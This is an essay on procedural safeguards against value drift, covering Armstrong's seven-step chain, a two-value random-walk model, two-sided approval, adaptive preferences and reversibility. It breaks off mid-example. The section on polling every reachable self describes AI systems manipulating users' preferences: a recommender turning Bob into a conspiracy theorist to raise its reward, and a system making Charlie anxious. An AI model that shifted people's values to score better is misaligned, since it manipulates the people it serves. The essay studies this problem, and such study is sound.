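# Procedural safeguards against cumulative value drift: reversibility, step limits and anchoring to original values

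## How values can drift through steps that each win approval

Value drift is change in what a person or a society values, whether for better or worse. It often happens in many small steps. The people who take each step may approve of it and still end up with values that those who took the first step would have rejected. A procedural safeguard restricts how people may move from one set of values to the next, without specifying which values are right.

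Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked through a case in a post titled "Mahatma Armstrong". It follows seven successive versions of himself:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to care about other people more than he does.
2. Armstrong 2 turns himself into a perfect utilitarian towards humans, someone who counts everybody's welfare equally, and starts to care more about animals.
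3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should rank above animals, and extends equal concern to every sentient creature.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear boundary, and extends his concern to everything alive.
5. Armstrong 5 has the same worry about life, since viruses sit on the border. He decides to value all worthwhile things, art and beauty included.
6. Armstrong 6 reflects that the right beholder could find beauty in anything, and makes himself value everything.
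7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to end all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. Other chains might end in a version of him who cares solely about preventing suffering, or one who is indifferent to everything. But the possibility is enough for him to want his initial values to prevail when they conflict with the later ones on a large scale. His argument does not justify using the initial values to block every small revision.

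He also denies that the later values gain any authority from having grown out of his own, because he thinks he would come to accept any system of values under torture. An imagined objector replies that torture is irrelevant, since Armstrong 7 stands at the end of a path that Armstrong himself wanted to follow. Armstrong answers that he is grateful for the warning and will change the path. He
says "something's going to have to give", but he doesn't know which part, because more altruism, control over his own motives and further learning all sound good to him.

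The post criticized coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal for artificial intelligence. Under this proposal, a powerful system should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Anyone who can repeatedly revise their own values is exposed to the same difficulty, even without AI.

Readers of the post disagreed about where the chain goes wrong. One imagined a human asking a machine to avoid such chains. The machine asks which step is the first it should forbid and what general rule forbids it, and the human has no answer. Another reader would forbid the first step, because it would be a remarkable coincidence to get several steps right without knowing what one is doing. A third would forbid only the last step, because it is plainly wrong while the earlier ones have reasons behind them.

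Others objected to the reasoning within the steps. They argued that to "value all worthwhile things" is circular, and that after the first steps the chain widens the class of beings who count as "others" rather than really increasing altruism. A person whose underlying principle was to increase pleasure and reduce pain would stop at the higher animals and never get to viruses or rocks. These objections are fair for this particular chain, but whether they resolve the problem depends on who is there to notice the mistake. One reader argued that Armstrong 1 would never fall for the circular step, so a more intelligent Armstrong 5 should be even less likely to. That works if each version reasons better than the one before, as Yudkowsky's proposal intends. Ordinary people and societies have no such guarantee, and a chain with better arguments in the middle could still end somewhere Armstrong 1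 would find appalling.

### Changed values and changed beliefs

Moral progress is change in values that is an improvement by some standard, whereas drift implies no such judgment. Anyone who uses the phrase "moral progress" therefore needs to state the standard, and finding one is harder than it looks. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered the suggestion that progress simply means people helping each other more. The most advanced world would then be one in which everyone lives for others all the time, a life that the computer scientist John McCarthy had compared to ants following each other round in a circle. People can sensibly ask whether more helping is always better, so they must already have some notion of progress beyond the proposed definition. This is the lesson of what philosophers call Moore's open question.

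Many apparent changes in values are actually changes in belief. A reader of *Whither Moral Progress?* described a society that holds, in both year 1 and year 500, that beings with our intelligence and our social and emotional lives deserve equal treatment. In year 500 its members discover that a group they had excluded has all of these traits, and they start treating that group equally. Their conduct improves by their own standards, but their moral judgment stays the same. Armstrong makes a similar distinction between two activities that are both called "thinking". Ten copies of a person who each spend a week on ten theorems are solving problems, while a copy who thinks about morality for ten thousand years is quite likely to change his values along the way.

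One way to distinguish a change in knowledge from a change in values is to tell the earlier self the new fact. If she immediately changes her verdict, her values were already the same. This is only a rough test because some steps involve both. One reader of the seven-step chain suggested that if his future self disagreed with him about animals, it would probably be because his future self understood sentience better. On that reading, Armstrong 3 has partly learned something. Armstrong 4 and Armstrong 5, however, have noticed that a boundary is vague and decided to move it, without learning anything new about any creature.

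Value drift can also be path-dependent, meaning that the same starting values can lead to different endpoints depending on which permitted steps come first. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, uses the term slightly more narrowly. It calls a civilisation's final values path-dependent if its early conditions allow some prediction of them, and a random walk if those values are basically random. Under that definition, a chaotic process, in which the start fixes the end but nobody could predict it, does not count as path-dependent. The wider sense is more useful to someone choosing a safeguard, who needs to know how many different endpoints a rule leaves open.

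### An example with two values

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a person gives each of two values, tradition and freedom, a score from 0 to 100. She starts at (50,50). The length of a step is the straight-line distance between its start and end, so adding 4 points to tradition and taking 3 from freedom is a step of length 5. Each of her successive selves approves any step of up to 5 points, in any direction.

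Ten steps of (+4,−3) take her to (90,20), while ten steps of (−4,+3) would have taken her to (10,80). Each endpoint is 50 points from the start, and the two are 100 points from each other. She approves of every step on either route at the time she takes it. The routes share the same starting values, rule of approval and number of steps, and differ only in the direction of the steps.

The problem, if there is one, is that approval of each step does not guarantee approval of the total change. The self at (50,50) approves of moving to (54,47), and the self at (54,47) approves of moving to (58,44). But (58,44) is 10 points from the start, twice as far as the first self is willing to go. Logicians would say that this kind of approval is not transitive, meaning that A can accept B and B can accept C without A accepting C. The relation "within 5 points of" is not transitive either, whereas "taller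 than" is.

Everyone in the story is consistent, because A and B are different judges. A single judge with a fixed scale who rates each state better than the last must also rate the final state better than the first. But in both Armstrong's chain and the example, the judge changes with every step.

A reader commenting on a later post by Armstrong described a case involving only one person, who improves their present state by some means such as fame, company or drugs, and keeps going. The reader suspected that this person might eventually find that every change had felt like an improvement, yet the state they had reached was worse than the original when they compared the two directly. In that case no single score could rank all the states, because each change would have to raise the score and yet the last state would have to score lower than the first. The reader offered this as an analogy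 and was unsure how far to push it, but drift of the (90,20) kind doesn't depend on it.

Drift needs no sense of direction either. Suppose that each step has a length of 5 points and a random direction, so that the steps partly cancel. After *n* steps the average squared distance from the start is *n* × 5², because the cross terms between different steps average out to zero. For 100 steps that makes 2,500, and the square root of this, the root-mean-square displacement, is 50 points. A hundred aimless steps therefore typically carry the person about as far as ten steps in a straight line. (The calculation ignores the ends of the scales. A walk that cannot pass 0 or 100 would stay somewhat closer to the middle.)

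The example makes drift easier than it would be for real people, who approve of changes in some directions and refuse others. Armstrong 1 welcomes a little more altruism but would presumably reject a little less. If every self approved only of steps towards freedom, (90,20) would be out of reach and the possible endpoints would lie closer together, but the person could still end up far from where she began.

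### Why any path looks like progress from its end

When the person reaches (90,20) and looks back, her past selves are 50 points away from her present values, then 45, then 40, and so on down to zero. If she measures moral quality by closeness to her present values, she sees steady improvement. She would have seen the same numbers had she ended up at (10,80) instead.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, applies this point to whole cultures. Anyone who accepts today's mainstream values will, almost by definition, find them closer to correct than earlier ones. Most people today regard the condemnation of slavery and aggressive war as an advance on the ages that admired Alexander the Great, but someone raised with Spartan warrior values would think modern culture is mistaken. Schwitzgebel imagines a culture's values as twenty-six parameters, each between −1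 and +1, that shift at random over time. People at the end of this process would still endorse whatever values they ended up with.

In the two-value random walk, the typical distance between the final values and those of *k* steps earlier is 5 × √*k*. That is 50 points at a hundred steps back, 25 points at twenty-five and 10 points at four, so the past seems to approach the present even though every step is random. *The Illusion of Ethical Progress* adds that if values varied along a single line, morals would appear to get worse about as often as they got better, apart from very recent history. With many dimensions, few of the available steps lead back, so a society rarely revisits an earlier state and its history seems to move in one direction. Momentum would strengthen this impression. An anonymous reader of Schwitzgebel's post described a random walk that tends to keep going in whatever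 direction it has already taken, so that a few chance steps at the start lead to a long trend that looks like an arc.

Schwitzgebel notes that people in many periods have complained that the young fall short of an imagined past, so not everybody sees moral progress. People can also imagine descendants who are better than they are. Yudkowsky, who had made the random-walk point in 2008, was unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees and found it easy to imagine a later civilisation that counted them as persons and condemned his own for neglecting them. He did not think this proved that progress exists, because someone who has watched the gap between past and present shrink may simply extend that trend into the future, without any independent idea of where it leads. He thought that answering the sceptic would require showing that moral change has a direction and explaining how people who lack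 an ideal come to acquire it.

In the example, the self before each step approves of it and the self at the end approves of the whole route, whether the route ends at (90,20) or (10,80). So neither kind of approval gives any reason to prefer one endpoint to the other. This weakens approval as evidence of which values are better, but it doesn't prove that history is a random walk. Evidence from many cultures could help settle that question.

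### Where reflection stops

One could reply that people who reflect carefully won't drift. The standard account of such reflection in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. A person compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases, adjusts whichever seems weaker, and continues until they agree.

Armstrong (2015), in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, attributed the problem to how this process ends. The person stops when her morality is consistent and she no longer feels any urge to change it. This test applies only to the morality she has by then. She starts from her original intuitions and hopes they will lead to a good result, but they are not part of the test. Armstrong 7 could pass it. If the process goes badly, we can say only that the outcome is stable.

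Some philosophers would welcome a process whose outcome doesn't depend on where it starts. If moral truth exists, a good method ought to lead people to it from wherever they begin. Armstrong acknowledges this view but replies that such processes have many stable stopping points, not just one or a small group. Readers of his seven-step post had the same dispute in the comments. One observed that if all the starting points lead to very few endpoints, the process determines the outcome more than the initial values do. Another imagined ten trillion starting points and a thousand endpoints, and took this as a sign that the process was flawed. A third saw nothing wrong with it, since most searches for a best answer have far fewer acceptable results than starting points. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the endpoints have any merit besides their stability, and the process cannot establish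 that they do.

There is some evidence that where careful reflection ends up depends on the route it takes. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes a computer model in which ten agents, each working alone, sort cases one at a time under a rule and sometimes find that an intuition conflicts with it. Suppose you believe in maximising average well-being, and someone argues that eugenics would do so. You can ignore your intuition that eugenics is wrong, put the case aside for later, change the principle, or change how strictly you apply it. Each is a correct use of the method, but your choice affects which principle you bring to the next case, how strictly you apply it, and which earlier cases are still unresolved.

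When the agents began with different rules, they finished on average with nearly ten different equilibria, almost one each. A shared starting rule helped, but the agents still tended to diverge. They diverged more when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because more intuitions meant more conflicts and so more choices. The number of equilibria stayed low when the agents shared a starting rule and also had the same habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider implausible for real people. They built the model to favour success, so they expect that agents in less ideal conditions would do no better, though they suspect that discussion helps real communities agree. The model shows that people can follow the method perfectly from the same start and still reach different equilibria, but it concerns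 rules for classifying cases and doesn't measure whether the agents would have rejected their endpoints at the outset.

Armstrong's second warning is that values can disappear. Errors of reasoning act like noise, which tends to end such a process too early, because a person who stumbles into a stable state stays in it. He gives the example of someone who wants to preserve human cultures and also cares about individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard. If she ever drops one, everything becomes much simpler, and she is unlikely to take it up again, because she has no conflict left to resolve and no longer holds the value that would have given her a reason to go back.

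One of his readers disagreed that consistency favours dropping values, because people can also reconcile values by finding better descriptions of what each was about. But the same reader gave a plausible example of a value lost through neglect. Few Westerners now honour their ancestors, although doing so conflicts with little else they believe. The practice takes effort, and the ancestors can't object when it stops.

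The two-value example leaves out this effect because every self in it would approve of a step back as readily as a step forward. The example could include it by adding a rule that a value whose score reaches 0 stays there. Some losses would then be permanent even though every step was small. Technology may have a similar effect. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists the ability to modify oneself in significant and lasting ways among the developments that could make path-dependent effects extremely persistent, though he is not very confident that they will occur.

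Sometimes people should simplify their values. Another reader of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* proposed that nobody should be allowed to resolve an inconsistency in a way that makes their morality less complex, and Armstrong liked the idea. Someone in the thread replied that a person with one moral code for her own race and another for everyone else would make her morality simpler by merging them, and that most people would call that an improvement.

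### Five safeguards

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, asked Armstrong why an idealised self with thousands of years to think couldn't spend the first few working out how to protect its values for the rest. Armstrong answered that he had already found problems in such schemes that other people had not expected, and that he barely trusted even himself to find the rest from inside the process. He preferred to settle as much as possible beforehand. Doing so risks lock-in, a state in which values can no longer change, whether or not they are good. Another participant in that discussion worried less about drift than about values becoming fixed in the wrong place, as they do in people who form their views in youth and never revise them.

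Five rules try to prevent the drift without freezing everything:

- **Two-sided approval** allows a step only if both the self before it and the self after it approve.
- **Reversibility** requires that people remain able to restore the earlier values. Whether anyone would then want to is a separate matter.
- **A step limit** caps how large, how frequent or how numerous the steps may be.
- **A distance limit** caps how far values may ever lie from the baseline, meaning the starting values or whatever set people have fixed as the point of comparison, however many steps they take.
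- **An endpoint check** requires the starting values to accept the place where the steps lead as well as the first step, so that someone judges the whole path and not each move separately.

Two questions apply to each of these rules. The first is whether the result still depends on the route, which in the example means whether the same person can still arrive at either (90,20) or (10,80) under the rule. The second is what moral progress the rule would have stopped, judged by a standard its defenders are willing to state.

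## Requiring approval from the self before and the self after a change

Two-sided approval requires the consent of both selves because each can catch a different kind of mistake. The earlier self can reject changes she finds abhorrent. If a cult could make her cruel and happy about it, she would refuse beforehand, and her later contentment would not override that refusal. The later self can reject changes that looked good in advance but turned out to be disappointing, such as a vow of poverty she took eagerly and regretted within a year.

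If only the later self had to approve, anyone able to change a person's values could make her approve of the change at the same time. But if the earlier self's approval were enough, she could commit herself to a life she would hate once she was living it.

The later self doesn't exist when the earlier self decides, so someone has to either predict her verdict or make the change and then ask her. Asking afterwards gives a better answer, but her refusal is useful only if people can still undo the change.

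### When the two selves disagree

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He has socialist ideals and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. In middle age he changes his mind and asks for her consent. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that the husband in front of her can't release her from a promise she made to the young man.

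Under two-sided approval, the peasants clearly get the estates, because revoking the document needs the consent of both selves and the young man refused in advance. The rule helps less with the earlier fading of his ideals, which he would also have refused but was never asked to approve. A person can bind her property, and sometimes other people, much more easily than her future opinions.

When the selves disagree, things stay as they were, which here means as the young man arranged them. Readers tend to side with him because giving land to peasants is generous. Suppose instead that he had sworn at twenty to keep the peasants landless, obtained the same promise from his wife, and at forty wanted to give them everything. By the standard that people who work the land have some claim to it, his change of mind would be moral progress, and the rule would block its effects just as firmly. (Advance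 directives, in which people give instructions about their own medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide, raise a similar conflict.)

The earlier self can also approve of a change that the later self rejects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts another of Parfit's cases, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life. Requiring approval from both selves blocks the change because his later self rejects it. His earlier self would not have blocked it alone, because becoming a poet isn't a mistake by his values.

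### Polling every reachable self

Carroll and colleagues study AI systems that change the preferences of the people they serve, as recommender systems and chatbots may do. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. At each step the system takes an action, the action affects what happens next, and a reward function scores the result. They replace the usual single, fixed reward function with one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change the world and also move the person into another cognitive state, where she would score the same events differently.

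The strictest rule considered is *unambiguous desirability*. A policy is a plan for what the system does in every situation, and it passes only if every reachable self rates it at least as high as inaction. A self is reachable if some policy might bring it about. In symbols, EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every reachable self θ, where EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) is the total score that θ expects from policy π. Each self scores the entire course of events on its own scale, including the steps that a different self would live through. Because each self compares only its own two totals, the rule doesn't require converting one self's points into another's.

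Their main example concerns Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. If the system does nothing, he has his natural outlook at the next step. The scores for each step are as follows:

| | Natural Bob's score | Conspiracist Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| The system shows him conspiracies | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 points from natural Bob and −300 from conspiracist Bob. Showing the material every time earns −300 and 300, and showing it once earns −80 and −100. Conspiracist Bob would prefer either of these to inaction, but natural Bob would reject both because each showing lowers his total by 110 points. This holds however long the process lasts, so inaction is the only policy that passes.

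Under less demanding rules, the system would convert Bob. Suppose the self living through each step scores it. Natural Bob scores the first showing at −100, and conspiracist Bob scores the next two at 100 each. The total is 100, against 30 for doing nothing, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If only the final self scores the outcome, conversion beats doing nothing even over a single step.

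In four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues tabulate, the unambiguous desirability rule leads to keeping the default. They accept that this caution is the rule's main weakness. They suggest that when no action passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

A second example shows a drawback of this caution. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at those times. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so the rule forbids the nudge as well. Many people would want a system to leave Bob alone and might still want it to nudge Diana, but no rule that looks only at these scores can do both. More information might separate the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues argue that collecting everything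 relevant would be very hard in practice, and that people in the two situations might well report the same numbers. If they are right, approval from any combination of selves isn't enough to distinguish corruption from improvement.

Bob has only two reachable selves, so polling all of them resembles asking the self before and the self after the change. In general, polling every reachable self is far more demanding, because one objection from a self who might never exist is enough to stop a change.

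The two rules also differ over changes that happen when the system does nothing. Suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and would return to his natural outlook if the system did nothing. Unambiguous desirability permits this because it always permits inaction, even though conspiracist Bob hates the result. Under two-sided approval, his recovery counts as a step that needs his approval, and he would refuse it. One could exempt changes that happen without anyone's intervention, but that would also exempt the fading of the Russian's ideals and the loss of many other values that people lose in the same way.

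Requiring unambiguous desirability doesn't always prevent an AI system from acting. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to do either. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. Encouraging either career therefore meets the requirement, even though the cook prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching. So the same starting point can lead to two different endpoints even when every reachable self has a veto. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a fair way of dividing the gains among the selves might settle the choice, but they leave this to later work.

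Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the person ends up more satisfied. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. A system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three. He always falls one unit short of his target, so he now drinks two. His score for his own situation drops from −1 to −5 because he worries more, but the policy still passes because even the anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one. Carroll and colleagues call the example implausible, but it shows a gap in the test: each version of Charlie evaluates how much water he drinks, but none directly evaluates becoming anxious. They suggest extending the model so that selves can evaluate a move from one reward function to another. Two-sided approval depends on that evaluation, since people must approve the change in values as well as its practical results.

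*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this model and argues that robustness makes alignment trivial without some way to evaluate changes in preference. It treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not inherently bad, and looks for practical ways to govern it without promising neutrality. That seems a reasonable response to a rule that so often recommends doing nothing. But someone then has to judge which changes are acceptable, and that person's values can drift too.

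For a society, the selves who approve are whole populations, and even a unanimous preference may not settle what to choose. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, consider a planner whose decisions change what the members of a group want. Everyone may now prefer an option that probably leads to low welfare over one that probably leads to high welfare. A planner who maximises long-run welfare would often overrule them. Where long-run welfare is the aim, Kulkarni and Neth therefore reject Parkes and Procaccia's earlier suggestion that an organisation should never choose an option when all its members prefer another. Because Kulkarni and Neth add up welfare across people's changing preferences, someone worried about drift could object that a planner might raise the total by making people easier to please, much as the system did with Bob.

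### Why the later self usually agrees

The later self's approval would matter more if people often regretted changes they had wanted. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker built a theory on the hypothesis that they don't. He wanted to judge an economy by how well it gives people what they want, even though the economy also shapes what they want. He compared this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

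In his model, a situation is a basket of goods, and each basket has its own preferences, the ones a person would settle into if she kept consuming it. He calls preferences *adaptive* if, for any two baskets *x* and *y*, a person who prefers *y* to *x* with the preferences that belong to *x* also prefers *y* to *x* with the preferences that belong to *y*. The same must hold when she merely finds *y* at least as good as *x*. For example, if a Berliner with adaptive preferences would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after moving there.

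The two selves agree by definition, but it is an empirical hypothesis that real people fit the definition. If the hypothesis is true of values, the later self will always endorse a change that the earlier self wanted, once she has settled in. Requiring her approval as well as the earlier self's would then block no additional changes. The timing of the question to the later self would also matter, because she may have regrets after a month that she no longer has after ten years.

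Later selves endorse many changes that earlier selves would have refused. A contented Berliner may not want to move to Paris, but may prefer it after living there for a while. Von Weizsäcker welcomes some of these changes. He argues that entrepreneurs, with Steve Jobs as his main example, launch products that most people would have turned down beforehand but are glad of afterwards, and that a society that decided everything by majority vote would stagnate. Requiring approval from both selves would cause the same stagnation, because people would have to want each new thing before they had tried it.

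Studies of demand for consumer goods give him some evidence that people who consumed more of something in the past want more of it now. He also calls the success of Western society over several centuries "proof" of the hypothesis, using the quotation marks himself. None of this evidence is about moral values, and people like the unhappy poet, if they exist, would be counterexamples. The hypothesis could be true of most changes in values but not all, and then the later self's approval would still be worth having for the exceptions.

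Von Weizsäcker also proved two theorems about improvement sequences. An improvement sequence is a series of situations in which the person prefers each new one to the last, judging by the preferences she has settled into at that point. The first theorem says that if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence leads back to where it began. The second says that if no improvement sequence is circular, preferences are adaptive and every situation has a fixed score that doesn't depend on the person's history. She can then get from *x* to *y* by improvements exactly when *y* has the higher score. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) combines the two theorems into the result that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

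Both theorems also assume that preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes in a basket or in the person don't cause sudden reversals, and that people always prefer more of every good. The first theorem requires a regularity condition on how different sets of preferences relate to each other, and the second assumes that people with a constant budget end up wanting the same things wherever they start.

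Without such conditions, a person can go round in a circle even though both selves approve of every step. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three situations:

- Someone used to A ranks B first, then A, then C.
- Someone used to B ranks C first, then B, then A.
- Someone used to C ranks A first, then C, then B.

She moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. She prefers each move both before and after making it, and she could repeat the cycle. Moral outlooks may be more like these three separate options than like baskets of goods that people can adjust one gram at a time, so relying on the theorem to rule out cycles in values would be rash.

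The theorem also doesn't address the main worry about drift. Von Weizsäcker considers someone at A who would refuse to jump straight to B, but who could get there by a series of smaller steps, each an improvement by the preferences she has when she takes it. If no such series leads back from B to A, he thinks we could in a certain sense call B superior. This is how he makes room for the idea of progress, as he had already done in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005). Armstrong saw a danger in the same kind of chain, because each step is welcome but the endpoint is unacceptable to the person at the start.

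The disagreement depends on an assumption that von Weizsäcker calls the Improvement Axiom: people would rather go through a series of improvements than stay where they are, even knowing that their preferences will change along the way, provided they don't expect to be led back to the start. He considers this a weak assumption, and for income and consumer goods it probably is. Most people would accept a lifetime of pay rises without asking what tastes they will have at the end, but Armstrong 1 would not accept a lifetime of moral improvements on the same terms if he knew about Armstrong 7.

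Experimental evidence suggests that people endorse moral positions simply because they believe they already hold them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 volunteers to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. Some volunteers rated general moral principles and others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should forbid large-scale surveillance of email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. The questionnaire was on a clipboard with a hidden patch of glue. When the volunteers turned back to their answers, the glue had pulled away a slip of paper, exposing reversed versions of two statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should forbid surveillance now seemed to have agreed that they should permit it. The researchers then asked the volunteers to explain some of their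 answers, including the two reversed ones.

The volunteers missed most of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one of the two. More than half (53%) at least once argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally said. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

A later self who is asked whether she approves of her values is in a similar position to these volunteers. She finds that she holds the values, assumes that she had good reasons, and can usually produce some. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the change was good, but her refusal would be stronger evidence that it was bad, because she would be objecting to something she was strongly inclined to defend. The comparison is imperfect, because the volunteers had misread a form, which is hardly a change of values in the ordinary sense, and they may not have cared much about some of the statements. The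 experiment also doesn't show how long their new opinions would have lasted.

### How much the earlier self can know

If later selves approve so easily, two-sided approval relies mainly on the earlier self, who has to judge a change she hasn't been through yet. She may also be wrong about how many more changes are coming.

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the reports of people ten years older, so that both described the same decade of life. At all ages, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. This was also true of values, which about 2,700 participants rated.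 In a smaller study, participants were willing to pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago now.

The main comparisons are between different people, and memory may exaggerate past change. For personality, the researchers checked the reports against a survey that had measured the same American adults about ten years apart, and the amounts of change were similar, but they had no such check for values. If the finding holds for values, it points to a weakness in the earlier self's approval, because she probably expects to stay where the next step takes her. In the two-value example, the self at (50,50) approves of (54,47) as a destination, but it is a stop on the way to (90,20).

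The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a more basic doubt in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about most. Her real example is having a first child. Her invented example is the chance to become a vampire, when your friends have all done it, love it, and tell you that no human could understand what it is like. People usually decide by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would value it. You can't do this for the outcome in which you change, because you don't know what it would be like to be the person you would become. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, since they formed it after the change had given them new preferences. Paul concludes that you can still choose rationally if you ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you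 would become.

If Paul is right, the earlier self can approve of finding out what the change is like but can't give informed approval to the values she will end up with. Requiring both approvals would then combine the earlier self's guess with the endorsement of a later self who has already adapted.

Agnes Callard (2018) replied in *Aspiration* that people seldom acquire important values all at once. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although she doesn't yet enjoy it very much. The student can't fully explain what is valuable about the music, but she knows that her understanding is poor and that there is more to grasp. Callard calls reasons like hers *proleptic* because they anticipate a value that the person will only appreciate properly later. Someone with such a reason already partly grasps the value she is working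 towards, so her approval before the change can be partly informed, even if she would explain it better afterwards.

This is a good answer for changes that people work at, but it doesn't cover gradual changes they don't seek, since the young Russian wasn't aspiring to lose his ideals. The answer also makes the two approvals less independent than the rule needs them to be. The aspirant treats her future self as the better judge of whether the effort was worthwhile, so her approval beforehand is partly a promise to defer to that self. If the class gave her bad taste instead of good, she would be deferring to the wrong judge, and both approvals would be wrong for the same reason.

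Paul's worry is also weaker when steps are small. Armstrong 1 knows fairly well what it would be like to care slightly more about other people, because he already cares about them somewhat. He doesn't have even a partial grasp of Armstrong 7's concern for rocks. Each self in the chain may understand the next well enough to give reasonably informed approval, even though the first understands almost nothing about the last.

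### The rule in the two-value example

In the two-value example, the selves before and after each 5-point step both approve of it, because the distance is the same measured from either end. All ten steps to (90,20) therefore have both approvals, as do all ten steps to (10,80), and the result still depends entirely on the route.

The rule does stop larger jumps. Nobody could take her straight from (50,50) to (90,20), because she would refuse beforehand and, under these numbers, the self at (90,20) would also refuse afterwards. This protection is useful to someone whose main fear is sudden indoctrination. But requiring only the earlier self's approval would also prevent the jump, and a patient manipulator could still move her to (90,20) over ten sessions.

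Requiring the later self's approval makes a difference only if the later self can disagree with the earlier one. Suppose people always regret losing tradition but never expect to. The earlier self then approves each step of (−4,+3), but the later self doesn't. The person can't reach (10,80), since every route there lowers her score for tradition at some point, but she can still reach (90,20). The requirement rules out some directions of change without limiting how far she can go in the others.

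Giving every reachable self a veto has the opposite effect. Suppose that each self is equally content with anything within 5 points of her own values, and beyond that prefers whatever is closer. The self at (50,50) doesn't object to moving to (54,47), a first step towards (90,20). But the possible self at (10,80) does, because she is 50 points from (50,50) and 55 points from (54,47). Likewise, the possible self at (90,20) objects to the first step towards (10,80). Because steps can go in any direction, every first step has some possible self on the opposite side who would veto it, and the person never leaves (50,50). None of the selves she would become on a direct route to (90,20) objects to the first step along it, so the vetoes all come from selves who would exist only if she had gone another way.

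## Keeping each change reversible

People who can't judge a change before trying it could still try it safely if they were able to go back. A rule of reversibility would therefore allow any change that people can undo. Going back takes three things:

- **A record** of the old values, detailed enough that someone could restore them from it.
- **Authority**, meaning that someone has the right and the means to restore them.
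- **Willingness**, meaning that whoever has the authority wants to use it.

A rule can guarantee that a record of the old value is kept and that someone has the authority to restore it, but not that anyone will want to, and drift usually removes that willingness. For example, libraries hold many descriptions of how people used to honour their ancestors, and anyone could take up the practice again without permission, but it stays rare because few people want to. Values that people have dropped seldom return, for the same reason.

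In the two-value example, the person who has reached (90,20) may have a diary describing her outlook at (50,50), and nobody prevents her from returning to that outlook. But going back in one move would be a change of 50 points, ten times the most she accepts. She would approve of a 5-point step towards her old values, but also of one in any other direction, so she has no particular reason to choose the step back.

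By contrast, an invader who burns a people's books and bans their customs destroys the record and the authority but may leave the people as eager as ever to restore what they had.

People also remain willing to reverse many ordinary mistakes. Someone who regrets a vow of poverty still judges her life by standards she had before the vow. Reversibility protects her well because she can recognise the mistake and will undo it if she can.

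### What a way back is worth

The economic case for keeping options open goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) gives the simplest version of their model, in which someone can develop a tract of land now or later but can never restore it afterwards.

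Suppose that a town can drain a marsh this year or next. Draining it this year brings an immediate benefit of 3. From next year, a drained marsh will bring either 10 or −8, with equal probability, and the town will find out which before it makes next year's decision. An undrained marsh brings 0 throughout. The town's choices have these values:

- Draining now is worth 3 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 4.
- Waiting is worth 1 if the town ignores what it will learn. It would plan to drain the marsh next year anyway, and 1 is the average of 10 and −8.
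- Waiting is worth 5 if the town uses what it learns, because it will drain the marsh only if the benefit is 10, and otherwise get 0.

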